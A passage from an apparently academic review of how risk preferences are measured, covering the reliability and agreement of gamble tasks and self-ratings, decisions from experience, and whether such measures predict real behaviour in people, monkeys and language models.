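observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose a gamble task has a reliability of 0.25 and a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.64. The square root of the product of these reliabilities is 0.4, so even if the task and the questionnaire measured the same trait, their scores would correlate at only 0.4. If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would observe 0.2 and might conclude that the two measures have little in common. Researchers who know the reliabilities can correct for this by dividing the observed 0.2 by 0.4, which gives 0.5.

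### Evidence from 33 long-running surveys

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this question. It uses data from 33 panels, which are surveys that follow the same people over time, with 579,114 respondents and 358 measures of risk preference. For some measures, people report how willing they are to take risks, and for others, how often they do risky things. The rest are behavioural tasks, in which people choose between options with uncertain payoffs. Most of these tasks involve gambles, but some are games, such as pumping up a simulated balloon that may burst.

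From 74,264 retest correlations, Bagaïni and colleagues estimated how reliable each type of measure is and how fast people change. In their model, the retest correlation after t years is

reliability × [(1 − c) + c × sᵗ]

where c is the share of the real differences between people that is open to change, and s is how much of that share carries over from one year to the next. For example, with a reliability of 0.6, a c of 0.5 and an s of 0.8, the correlation is 0.54 after one year and about 0.33 after ten. At t = 0 it equals the reliability, because nobody has had time to change.

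| Type of measure | Example | Reliability | Highest | Lowest | Agreement within the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated willingness | General willingness to take risks | 0.61 | recreation, 0.66 | work, 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | Drinks in the past week | 0.60 | smoking, 0.91 | ethics, 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Behavioural task | Share of risky choices | 0.25 | investment, 0.33 | insurance, 0.21 | 0.20 |

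By this estimate, three quarters of the variance in people's scores on behavioural tasks is error. Self-ratings are slightly less reliable than questionnaires about major personality traits, while behavioural tasks are less reliable than even questions about people's current emotions. However, only 1,674 of the retest correlations came from behavioural tasks, and differences between panels accounted for more of the variation in them all (19%) than the type of measure did (4%). Part of the gap in reliability between self-ratings and tasks may therefore reflect how particular surveys ran their tasks.

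A measure can be reliable without capturing risk preference. Smoking is probably the steadiest habit in the table because it is addictive. How often people drive dangerously depends partly on whether they own a car.

Retest correlations fall as the interval grows, but they fall less for behavioural tasks, where they are low even over short intervals. This suggests that the low correlations for these tasks reflect noise more than changes in people's preferences. Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018), in *Risk Preference*, had earlier estimated the five-year retest correlation at about 0.2 for choices between gambles and 0.5 for self-ratings. The 0.2 is quite uncertain, and they found no data on gambles over longer intervals.

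Like personality scores, self-ratings of risk preference are more stable in middle age than in youth or old age. Reports of drinking, smoking and drug use follow a similar pattern, but the stability of behavioural tasks hardly varies with age. All types of measure are about as stable for men as for women.

Agreement between different measures is low. The average correlation is 0.17 across all pairs and about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. Correcting for error with the formula above raises the correlation between two behavioural tasks from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.25, or 0.8. For a behavioural task and a self-rating, even a correlation of 0.1 rises only to about 0.26. These estimates are rough because they combine averages from different people and measures, but they suggest that error accounts for much of the low agreement among tasks and can't explain the low agreement between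 tasks and self-ratings.

Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of measures agreed. Whether the two measures concerned the same domain, such as health or investment, accounted for 11%, and whether they were of the same type accounted for 7.5%.

### Thirty-nine measures on the same people

Each panel used only a few measures. *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017) used 39, which 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spent a day completing in Basel or Berlin. Nine were scores from behavioural tasks, 22 were self-ratings and eight were reports of risky acts. The average correlation was 0.20 between pairs of self-ratings, but only 0.08 between pairs of behavioural scores and 0.06 between a behavioural score and a self-rating.

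To illustrate how little the tasks agreed, Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from boldest to most cautious on each behavioural score and averaged each person's ranks. The averages were almost as close together as random rankings would have made them. If the tasks had agreed, the averages would have been spread widely, because the same people would have ranked near the top each time.

Frey and colleagues then found a general factor of risk preference, which they called R. A general factor is a single score that accounts for what many measures have in common, as general intelligence does for different mental tests. R contributed to many of the self-ratings and reports of risky acts, and accounted for 61% of the variance that the model could explain. But it accounted for almost none of the variance in the behavioural scores. When Frey and colleagues kept only the 13 measures that fitted best,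 none was behavioural.

However, the behavioural tasks that involved choices between gambles with stated probabilities shared a smaller factor of their own, separate from R. People who took more risks in one of these tasks tended to take more in the others, but this tendency did not predict how daring they considered themselves. People who were better with numbers took slightly more risks, as measured by this factor.

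Six months later, 109 participants repeated the measures. The average retest correlation was 0.68 for self-ratings, 0.65 for reports of risky acts and 0.46 for behavioural scores. R had a retest correlation of 0.85.

### How much the answer depends on the task

Correlations compare people's ranks, but economists often want the value of r itself. Two tasks could rank people in the same order and still give different average values of r, or the reverse. In practice, both the ranks and the averages vary from task to task. *Eliciting risk attitudes* (Crosetto, 2025), a lecture to economists, presents estimates for five tasks from Crosetto's research with Antonio Filippin. The table converts them to the r used here and adds what the coin toss for $100 would be worth to someone with that r.

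| Task | r, men | r, women | Value of the coin toss, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holt and Laury's price list | 0.57 | 0.63 | $20 |
| Menu of even chances | 0.31 | 0.57 | $37 |
| Collecting boxes | 0.30 | 0.27 | $37 |
| Investment task | 0.14 | 0.23 | $45 |
| Balloon task | −0.13 | −0.03 | $54 |

In the box task, a participant decides how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box adds the same amount to her winnings, but one contains a bomb, and if she collects that one she wins nothing. The balloon task is similar, except that participants don't know how likely the balloon is to burst, so estimating r from their choices requires a guess about what they believe.

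A researcher using the price list would conclude that men are strongly risk averse, while one using the balloon task would call them mildly risk seeking. The gap between men and women is clear in the menu and the investment task but not statistically significant in the price list or the box task.

According to Mata and colleagues, the behavioural measures did not agree any better when researchers compared the estimated parameters of expected utility theory or prospect theory instead of raw scores. Andreas Pedroni, Frey and colleagues tried this approach in a companion paper in 2017. It could have improved agreement because a decision theory should allow for differences in the tasks' payoffs and probabilities. Researchers now call the disagreement between measures the risk elicitation puzzle.

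### Would more answers solve the problem?

The simplest explanation is that each person makes too few choices. If errors are independent, averaging k repetitions of a measure with reliability R gives a reliability of

kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

Five repetitions of a task with a reliability of 0.25 would therefore reach about 0.63, slightly higher than a typical self-rating.

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv (2019), in *Experimenting with Measurement Error*, developed an alternative to averaging for dealing with the noise. Their correction needs only two versions of each measure, such as two price lists with different payoffs. If the errors in the two versions are independent, whatever the versions have in common must come from the person. The method uses each version to correct the other and combines the results. In a sample of 819 students, correlations between three gamble tasks and a self-rating ranged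 from 0.13 to 0.47 before the correction and from 0.19 to 0.71 after it.

Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied the same correction to data from 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Participants filled in three kinds of price list, rated their own willingness to take risks, and did a savings task, dividing €75 between an earlier payment and a later one that was sometimes uncertain.

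| Measures compared | Correlations before | Correlations after |
|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Price lists and the savings task | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Different self-ratings | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Tasks and self-ratings | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Noise therefore explains much of the disagreement between price lists, which seem to measure nearly the same thing, but much less of the disagreement between price lists and the savings task, or between any task and self-ratings. When Frey and colleagues corrected their correlations for measurement error, the gap between behavioural tasks and self-ratings remained. They were reluctant to rely on the corrected figures because dividing by a very low reliability can turn a small chance correlation into a large one.

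The correction assumes that a person's errors in the two versions are independent. Someone who always switches near the middle of a list will do so in both versions, and the correction will count this habit as a preference. Participants in Bokern and colleagues' study filled in all their price lists in one session, so some of the agreement of 0.60 to 0.88 may come from such habits.

Other evidence also suggests that independent noise isn't the whole problem. In Frey and colleagues' data, combining several gamble tasks into one factor did not make the scores much more stable over six months, although it should have averaged out independent errors. Most behavioural measures in the panels already included several choices, whereas most self-ratings were a single question. A person answering that question can draw on years of remembered behaviour, so one self-rating may contain more information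 than a dozen choices between gambles.

### Errors that come back

Some errors come from the task itself and recur every time a person does it. If an investment task makes someone split her money evenly because that seems sensible, she will probably split it evenly next year too. Averaging her choices across repetitions of the task would only measure this habit more precisely.

This explanation fits the evidence that people choose much more consistently within a task than across tasks. In a British survey of 661 people cited by Bokern and colleagues, scores on two price lists with different stakes correlated at 0.67, but scores on different kinds of gamble task correlated at only 0.12 to 0.19. The behavioural scores in Basel and Berlin had an average retest correlation of 0.46 over six months, compared with 0.08 between different scores on the same day.

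Tasks also make different demands. Mata and colleagues report that older people look bolder than younger ones in some tasks and more cautious in others. They tend to look bolder in tasks where people must learn from experience that a tempting option is bad, perhaps because older people learn more slowly.

Crosetto tested how much of the difference between average estimates comes from the mechanics of the tasks. A menu of six gambles, for example, can't distinguish one strong risk seeker from another. He simulated 100,000 people with known preferences doing four of the tasks, and calculated r from their choices. In some simulations their preferences varied at random, and in others 10% of them picked an answer at random. The mechanics explained part of the differences between tasks, particularly for the menu and the box task, but not the low r in the investment task. Crosetto concluded that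 correcting for these biases, like correcting for noise, helps only a little.

### Good experiments and poor tests of people

A task can also be unreliable because people are too similar on it. Suppose that people's true number of safe choices on a price list typically differs from the average by one, and that random error is also about one. The reliability is

1² / (1² + 1²) = 0.5

If people's true scores typically differed by two, the same list with the same amount of error would have a reliability of 0.8.

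Experimenters have often looked for gambles on which most people agree. Most people gave the same answer to Kahneman and Tversky's first common ratio question, so it is a striking demonstration but a poor way to tell those people apart. In Holt and Laury's first sessions, three quarters of subjects made four, five or six safe choices, so one mistaken choice could move a person past a large part of the group in the ranking.

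Mata and colleagues trace this conflict to a division that the psychologist Lee Cronbach described in 1957. Experimental psychologists change a situation, measure the effect on the average person, and treat differences between people as a nuisance. Correlational psychologists study those differences. Most gamble tasks came from the experimental tradition. Bagaïni and colleagues add that a tightly structured task may override people's individual tendencies, much as nearly everyone stops at a red light.

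Frey and colleagues' results are some evidence against this explanation. Relative to the average score, the behavioural scores varied between people about as much as the self-ratings did. But that variation includes random error, so the real differences between people could still have been small.

### Several preferences or none

Perhaps the measures disagree because risk preference is more than one trait. A mountaineer may insure everything she owns, and a heavy smoker may keep his savings in the bank. Besides the general factor R, Frey and colleagues found separate factors for risks in health, finance, recreation, traffic and work, for impulsivity, and for choices between gambles. Economists and psychologists also often mean different things by risk. Economists usually mean the spread of possible payoffs, while many psychologists mean the chance of harm, and an aversion to one need not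 imply an aversion to the other.

This would explain why gamble tasks agree with one another better than they agree with self-ratings. It fits less well with the finding that price lists agree only weakly with the savings task, since both involve modest sums of money. But in the savings task people divide money between two dates, so their choices also depend on patience and may depend on how much they trust the later payment to arrive.

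A more radical possibility is that people have no general risk preference and instead construct a preference for each question, as Slovic and others argued about prices and choices. A balloon on a screen may bring different things to mind than a table of probabilities. In 2014, Daniel Friedman and colleagues reviewed nearly seventy years of attempts to estimate risk preferences and wondered "whether the failure to find stable results is the result".

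That conclusion is too strong for gambles alone. The corrected correlations between price lists and the common factor in Basel and Berlin suggest that people carry something from one gamble task to the next. It may be a taste for risk, a way of handling numbers or a mixture of the two. On the present evidence, it is not the trait that people describe when they call themselves risk takers. The next section covers whether either one predicts what people do with their savings and their health.

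### In defence of gamble tasks

Self-ratings have done better than choices between gambles in every comparison so far, but some of their success may be artificial. The ratings share a format, so a person who tends to choose high numbers on one ten-point scale may do so on the next, and her answers will agree whatever the questions are about. Her answers may also agree because they reflect the same self-image. Someone who thinks of herself as adventurous can say so consistently for decades without being more adventurous than her neighbours.

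Frey and colleagues' methods may also have made them more likely to find R. Thirty of their 39 measures were self-reports, and a general factor tends to reflect what most of the measures have in common. Some of the questionnaires covered impulsivity, boredom and thrill seeking, so R may be broader than risk preference. Participants also completed the questionnaires in one block, which could have made their answers more alike. Frey and colleagues reply that participants did the behavioural tasks together too, but their scores on those tasks were not similarly alike.

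They also point to ratings by people who know the person well. In a review of research on impulsivity, self-ratings correlated at about 0.5 with ratings by relatives or acquaintances, compared with about 0.1 for behavioural tasks. This agreement makes it hard to dismiss the self-ratings as pure self-deception, although friends may simply repeat what a person says about herself. Impulsivity is also not the same as a preference between gambles.

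A stronger defence of gambles is that self-ratings don't provide some of the measurements economists need. A rating of 7 out of 10 doesn't imply any particular certainty equivalent for a coin toss, and it can't be used to separate the curvature of utility from probability weighting. The scale also has no fixed unit. A retired man who rates himself 7 may be comparing himself with other pensioners, while his granddaughter compares herself with other students. A gamble offers both of them the same money with the same probabilities. Crosetto notes that questionnaire results are not suitable for economic models.

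Low reliability also matters less when researchers study a group. Suppose each person's number of safe choices is off by about 1.5 in either direction. That makes it hard to rank individuals by how cautious they are, but in an average over 100 people the error shrinks to about 0.15. Holt and Laury could therefore detect that large real stakes added about two safe choices without knowing much about any individual. However, averaging doesn't remove errors that push everyone's answers in the same direction, as some of the errors described earlier do.

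The best measure therefore depends on its use. Crosetto advises researchers who only want to control for differences in risk preference to ask people directly. For those who need a parameter, he recommends a task that adds little bias, such as Holt and Laury's list or the box task. A bank that wants to know which of two customers is more cautious should not rely on a single price list, since a shift of one row in a customer's choices could reverse the answer.

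## How well do simple gambles represent risks outside the laboratory?

A bank cares how its customers choose between gambles only if those choices help predict what they will do with their savings. Psychologists have long had doubts about whether they do. Lopes (1983), in *Some thoughts on the psychological concept of risk*, made the fruit fly comparison mentioned earlier but also argued that relying on simple gambles had narrowed psychologists' idea of risk.

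A woman who is thinking of leaving her job to open a café cannot know the probability that it will fail, and the evidence she has may be hard to interpret. She can also plan, for example by opening only at weekends at first, keeping her old job until she sees how things go, and closing the café if it loses money for six months. Someone who bets on a coin toss can't plan in this way, because the bet is settled as soon as the coin lands.

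People's goals also affect which gambles they choose. Suppose someone needs $50 for a train ticket home and can have either $45 for sure or a 50% chance of $100. She may take the gamble even if she strongly dislikes risk, because $45 won't get her home. A researcher who didn't know about the ticket would conclude that she is hardly risk averse.

Besides the unknown probabilities, planning and goals that Lopes discussed, simple gambles leave out control over the outcome. The café owner can improve her chances by working longer hours or changing the menu, but effort doesn't improve the odds of a coin toss.

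### Learning the odds instead of reading them

Someone deciding whether to take a medicine may have a leaflet that states how often each side effect occurs. Someone deciding whether to cycle without a helmet mostly relies on what happened on earlier rides. Psychologists call the first a decision from description and the second a decision from experience.

To study decisions from experience, researchers often give people two buttons, one for each option. Each press shows a payoff drawn at random from that option. People can press the buttons as often as they like at no cost before making one choice that counts. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who learned about gambles this way with people who read the probabilities. The table shows how many took the gamble.

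| Choice | Read the probabilities | Sampled the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4, or a sure 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32, or a sure 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or a sure loss of 3 | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or a sure loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

In every row, the people who sampled chose as if the gamble's rarer outcome mattered less. In the first row, for example, they seem to have worried less about the 20% chance of winning nothing.

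One reason is that they didn't sample much. They typically drew about 15 payoffs in total, or roughly seven from each option. The probability of never seeing the 32 in seven draws is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so nearly half of the people who draw seven times would think the second gamble never pays anything. With the first gamble, about 58% would see the zero at most once in seven draws, which makes it look rarer than it is.

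Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 data sets in which people learned about gambles by sampling outcomes with matching data on described gambles, for a total of more than 70,000 choices. Choices from description and from experience differed in the expected direction in 21 of the 33 data sets that allowed a direct comparison, by 9.7 percentage points on average. The gap was about 20 points when one option was a sure amount and nearly disappeared when both options were gambles. By another measure, based on the predictions of prospect theory, the gap shrank when both options were gambles but did not disappear. Paying people for their choices made no detectable difference.

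People who could stop sampling whenever they liked drew a median of 20 payoffs, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome. Small samples also make choices look easier than they are, which may be why people stop so early. The average payoffs people saw from the two options typically differed by about 40%, while the expected values of described options differed by 19%.

Small samples are the largest cause of the gap, but they can't be the only one. Some experimenters made people draw 100 times, or arranged the draws to match the true probabilities. Across experiments that reduced or removed sampling error like this, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases where people happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequencies, and the gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data.

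Its other causes are less clear. People's later draws predicted their choices better than their earlier draws did, which could mean that they forget or discount what they saw first. But this happened only when people decided when to stop drawing, so they may instead have stopped when a run of good payoffs made one option look attractive.

It is also unclear whether people who sample give too little weight to the rare outcomes they have seen. Researchers have tested this by estimating probability weighting from the frequencies people observed rather than from the true probabilities. Twelve analyses found that people gave rare outcomes too little weight, and 14 found that they gave them too much. Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how researchers set up the task.

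The gap means that results from described gambles may not apply to risks people learn about from experience. Prospect theory gives small probabilities extra weight, which may fit someone who reads about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flood but not her neighbour, who has lived by the river for 20 years and never seen one. The button task is also much simpler than most experience. As Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The future of decisions from experience*, people in these experiments usually choose between just two options based on numbers.

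### Large prizes are usually unlikely

Outside the laboratory, the size of a prize is often a clue to the chance of winning it. In *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Pleskac and Hertwig looked for this relationship in roulette, 34,443 bets on British horse races, life insurance, the choice of bulls for breeding dairy cows, submissions to psychology journals, and bargaining experiments. In each case, better payoffs were less likely.

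Markets explain much of this. A seller who offers generous odds loses money, and one who offers very poor odds loses customers, so the price of a bet tends towards its expected value. For a bet with a single prize, this means that

chance of winning ≈ cost of playing / prize

Dividing the price of a ticket by the prize gives an estimate of the chance of winning, so a $2 ticket for a $20 prize should win about 10% of the time. On average, these estimates were off by half a percentage point in roulette, 1.7 points in life insurance and 4 points in horse racing.

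Removing bad options has a similar effect. In a catalogue of bull semen, the expected profit from a bull's daughters had a correlation of −0.39 with the chance of conception. Among all 1,905 bulls the companies could choose from, the correlation was only −0.13. Companies don't sell semen from bulls that are poor on both counts, so farmers have to trade one quality off against the other.

Experimenters often deliberately break the link between prizes and probabilities, because varying the two independently makes it easier to separate their effects. In Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems, prizes of about a month's income came with probabilities ranging from 0.2% to 90%. Pleskac and Hertwig found nothing like this range in the real environments they studied.

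People seem to know that large prizes are unlikely. In one experiment, 138 students earned $2 each and could then pay that $2 to draw one of 100 marbles. Each student knew the prize, which was $2.50, $4, $10 or $20, but not how many marbles would win. The larger the prize, the fewer winning marbles students expected, and those who expected fewer were less likely to play. But their estimates fell less steeply than the rule implies, and they were too optimistic about the large prizes. About 85% played for $10 or $20, compared with about 60% for the smaller prizes.

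The expectation that large prizes are unlikely can look like an attitude to uncertainty. In one experiment, students in Basel imagined winning money by drawing a red marble from either an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles or an urn with an unknown mixture. The share who preferred the known urn was 63% when the prize was 10 Swiss francs and 81% when it was 1,000 francs. Economists usually explain this preference as a dislike of unknown probabilities, but some people may have reasoned that an urn with such a large prize probably contains few red marbles.

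The same habit could affect choices when the probabilities are stated. Suppose a person values every pound equally, but suspects that an 80% chance of 4,000 pounds is too good to be true and treats it as a 70% chance. The gamble is then worth 2,800 pounds to her, so she takes a sure 3,000 and looks risk averse. We don't yet know whether people do this, because Pleskac and Hertwig tested choices in which at least one probability was missing.

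### Predicting investment, insurance, health and work

The most direct test of a gamble task is whether people who look cautious in it are also cautious in life. Charness, Garcia and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Do measures of risk attitude in the laboratory predict behavior under risk* on 1,122 members of a Dutch survey panel (average age 51). Each person completed one of five measures of risk preference: Holt and Laury's list, a menu of 50-50 gambles, an investment task, a pair of longer price lists that allow for probability weighting, or a self-rating. Everyone also made three financial decisions in the experiment, about a portfolio, insurance and a mortgage. The study used survey data on six kinds of real behaviour.

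The measures predicted some of the decisions inside the experiment. Nearly all the measures were related to how people divided money between safe and risky projects in the portfolio task, but even the best one, together with age, sex and income, explained only 11% of the variation.

In a study by Charness and colleagues, choices between simple gambles did not predict what people did outside the laboratory. The researchers tested six scores, four from gamble tasks and two from self-ratings, against six behaviours. None of the 36 results was statistically significant even at the 10% level, although three or four would be expected to be by chance alone. The researchers then pooled the scores from the four gamble tasks. The table shows how behaviour differed for people whose pooled scores suggested they were less risk averse. The first two effects are for a difference of one standard deviation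 (a measure of people's typical distance from the average) in the pooled score, and the others are for about two thirds of a standard deviation.

| Behaviour | Difference for less risk-averse people | Expected direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Total savings | −0.04 standard deviations | yes |
| Share of money in risky investments | −0.03 standard deviations | no |
| Owns investment property | −0.6 percentage points | no |
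| Has life or similar financial insurance | −1.7 percentage points | yes |
| Accepts a higher deductible in health insurance | +1.0 percentage points | yes |
| Is self-employed | −0.1 percentage points | no |

Three of the six differences are in the expected direction, as many as would be expected by chance. However, the study was too small to rule out weak effects. The researchers calculated that reliably detecting effects of this size would take from 1,763 people for insurance to more than 140,000 for self-employment. Only 4% of the sample were self-employed, and only 5% owned investment property.

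Pooling scores from the four tasks may also have obscured the results, because a person's score depended heavily on which task she received. The menu gave an average r of about 2.25, while the other three tasks gave averages between 0.31 and 0.57.

Noise in the tasks can explain only part of the failure. Bagaïni and colleagues estimated the reliability of behavioural tasks at 0.25, which implies that a perfectly reliable task would have shown effects about twice as large. The effects for savings and risky investments would still have been less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

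A more basic problem is that the real behaviours were only weakly correlated with one another. The highest correlation was 0.17, between owning investment property and having financial insurance, so no single score could have predicted all six behaviours well. People's financial decisions also depend on how likely they think a loss is, on their partner's wishes and on professional advice, which more than half of American households seek.

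Earlier results were mixed. Studies reviewed by Charness and colleagues linked choices on Holt and Laury's list to smoking, heavy drinking, being overweight and not wearing a seat belt. A British study with a representative sample found no link between several measures of risk preference and smoking, eating junk food or saving regularly, although one gamble task was related to eating fruit and vegetables and another to having a private pension. In other studies, entrepreneurs often described themselves as more willing to take risks than other people did, but chose much like everyone else in laboratory tasks. When researchers test several measures against many behaviours, a few links will appear by chance, so scattered findings like these are weak evidence.

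Newer research suggests that risk aversion may be the wrong thing to measure. Healthcare Economist's *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior* summarises a 2026 study by Schneider and Sutter of 658 people aged 10 to 21. They measured risk aversion and also prudence, which concerns whether the unusual outcomes of a gamble are good or bad. One of their questions offered these two gambles, each with four equally likely payoffs:

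- 30, 70, 100 or 100
- 50, 50, 80 or 120

Both gambles have an expected value of 75, and their payoffs are equally spread out around it. The first has an unusually bad outcome and the second an unusually good one, so a prudent person prefers the second. Prudence was strongly related to health behaviour, but risk aversion was not. The link with prudence was clearest for addictive smartphone use, and also appeared for smoking, drinking and being overweight.

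Researchers could not have found this with a standard estimate of r, because the power function that most of them use treats everyone who is risk averse as prudent too. Gambles may therefore predict some behaviour if researchers ask about more than the spread of payoffs. Researchers will need to study other groups and behaviours to learn how far this result extends.

Researchers may also have been trying to predict the wrong choices. Renato Frey, who led the earlier study of 39 measures, and his colleagues asked 4,380 people in Switzerland to name one risky choice that they or someone they knew had faced. According to Neuroscience News' *The Hidden Risks You Make Every Day*, choices about work were the most common, followed by health, money, social life, traffic and recreation. Younger adults often mentioned quitting a job, while older adults often mentioned accepting a new one. The mix hardly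 changed during the COVID-19 pandemic.

Frey and colleagues used the answers to make an inventory of 100 choices. In a follow-up with 933 people, they found some evidence that a general risk preference extends to these choices. Survey respondents were asked for a single choice, so they probably named memorable decisions and left out small everyday risks. Still, changing jobs is a major risk for many people, and researchers who ask only whether people are self-employed miss most of that risk.

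### Control or resemblance

Researchers who use gambles to test a theory can argue that the gambles don't need to resemble ordinary life. Expected utility theory, as a description of behaviour, is supposed to cover all choices under risk. If many people reliably violate its independence axiom, the theory is wrong about them, however artificial the gambles are. To show a violation, a researcher has to know the payoffs and probabilities and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible with real decisions. For example, a woman who leaves her job to open a café may like risk, but she may also be overconfident or dislike her boss.

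Pleskac and Hertwig accept this defence despite their criticism of laboratory gambles. They recommend using specially designed gambles to decide between theories, and realistic gambles to learn how well people cope with their environment. They also ask whether people would violate independence and transitivity as often when choosing between more realistic gambles.

A theory may also apply outside the laboratory even if individual scores do not predict behaviour there. Economists have used prospect theory to explain bets on horse races and purchases of lottery tickets. They did this by fitting the theory to that behaviour, often with extra assumptions. That is easier than predicting what a particular bettor will do from her choices in an experiment. The defence therefore works for tests of theories but does not help a bank predict what its customers will do.

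### Animals and language models

Animals can't read probabilities, so they have to learn the odds by experience. Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and Schultz (2019), in *Probability Distortion Depends on Choice Sequence in Rhesus Monkeys*, trained two monkeys for more than 10,000 trials to recognise bars whose height showed an amount of juice and whose width showed the chance of getting it. The monkeys then chose between gambles and sure amounts. They gave small probabilities too much weight when different gambles alternated, as people often do with described gambles, but too little when the same gamble was repeated. The bars were identical in both cases, so the weighting depended on the sequence of gambles and was not a fixed trait of the animal.

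Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models gambles described by either stated probabilities or lists of past payoffs. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly followed expected value in both formats, while the choices of conversational models changed considerably with the format. Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026), in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested 54 models and analysed the 29 that answered competently and consistently enough. A model's answers to a questionnaire about risk predicted how risky its advice was on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to change careers, but its choices between gambles did not. Likewise, people's questionnaire answers predicted who preferred riskier advice, but their choices between gambles did not.
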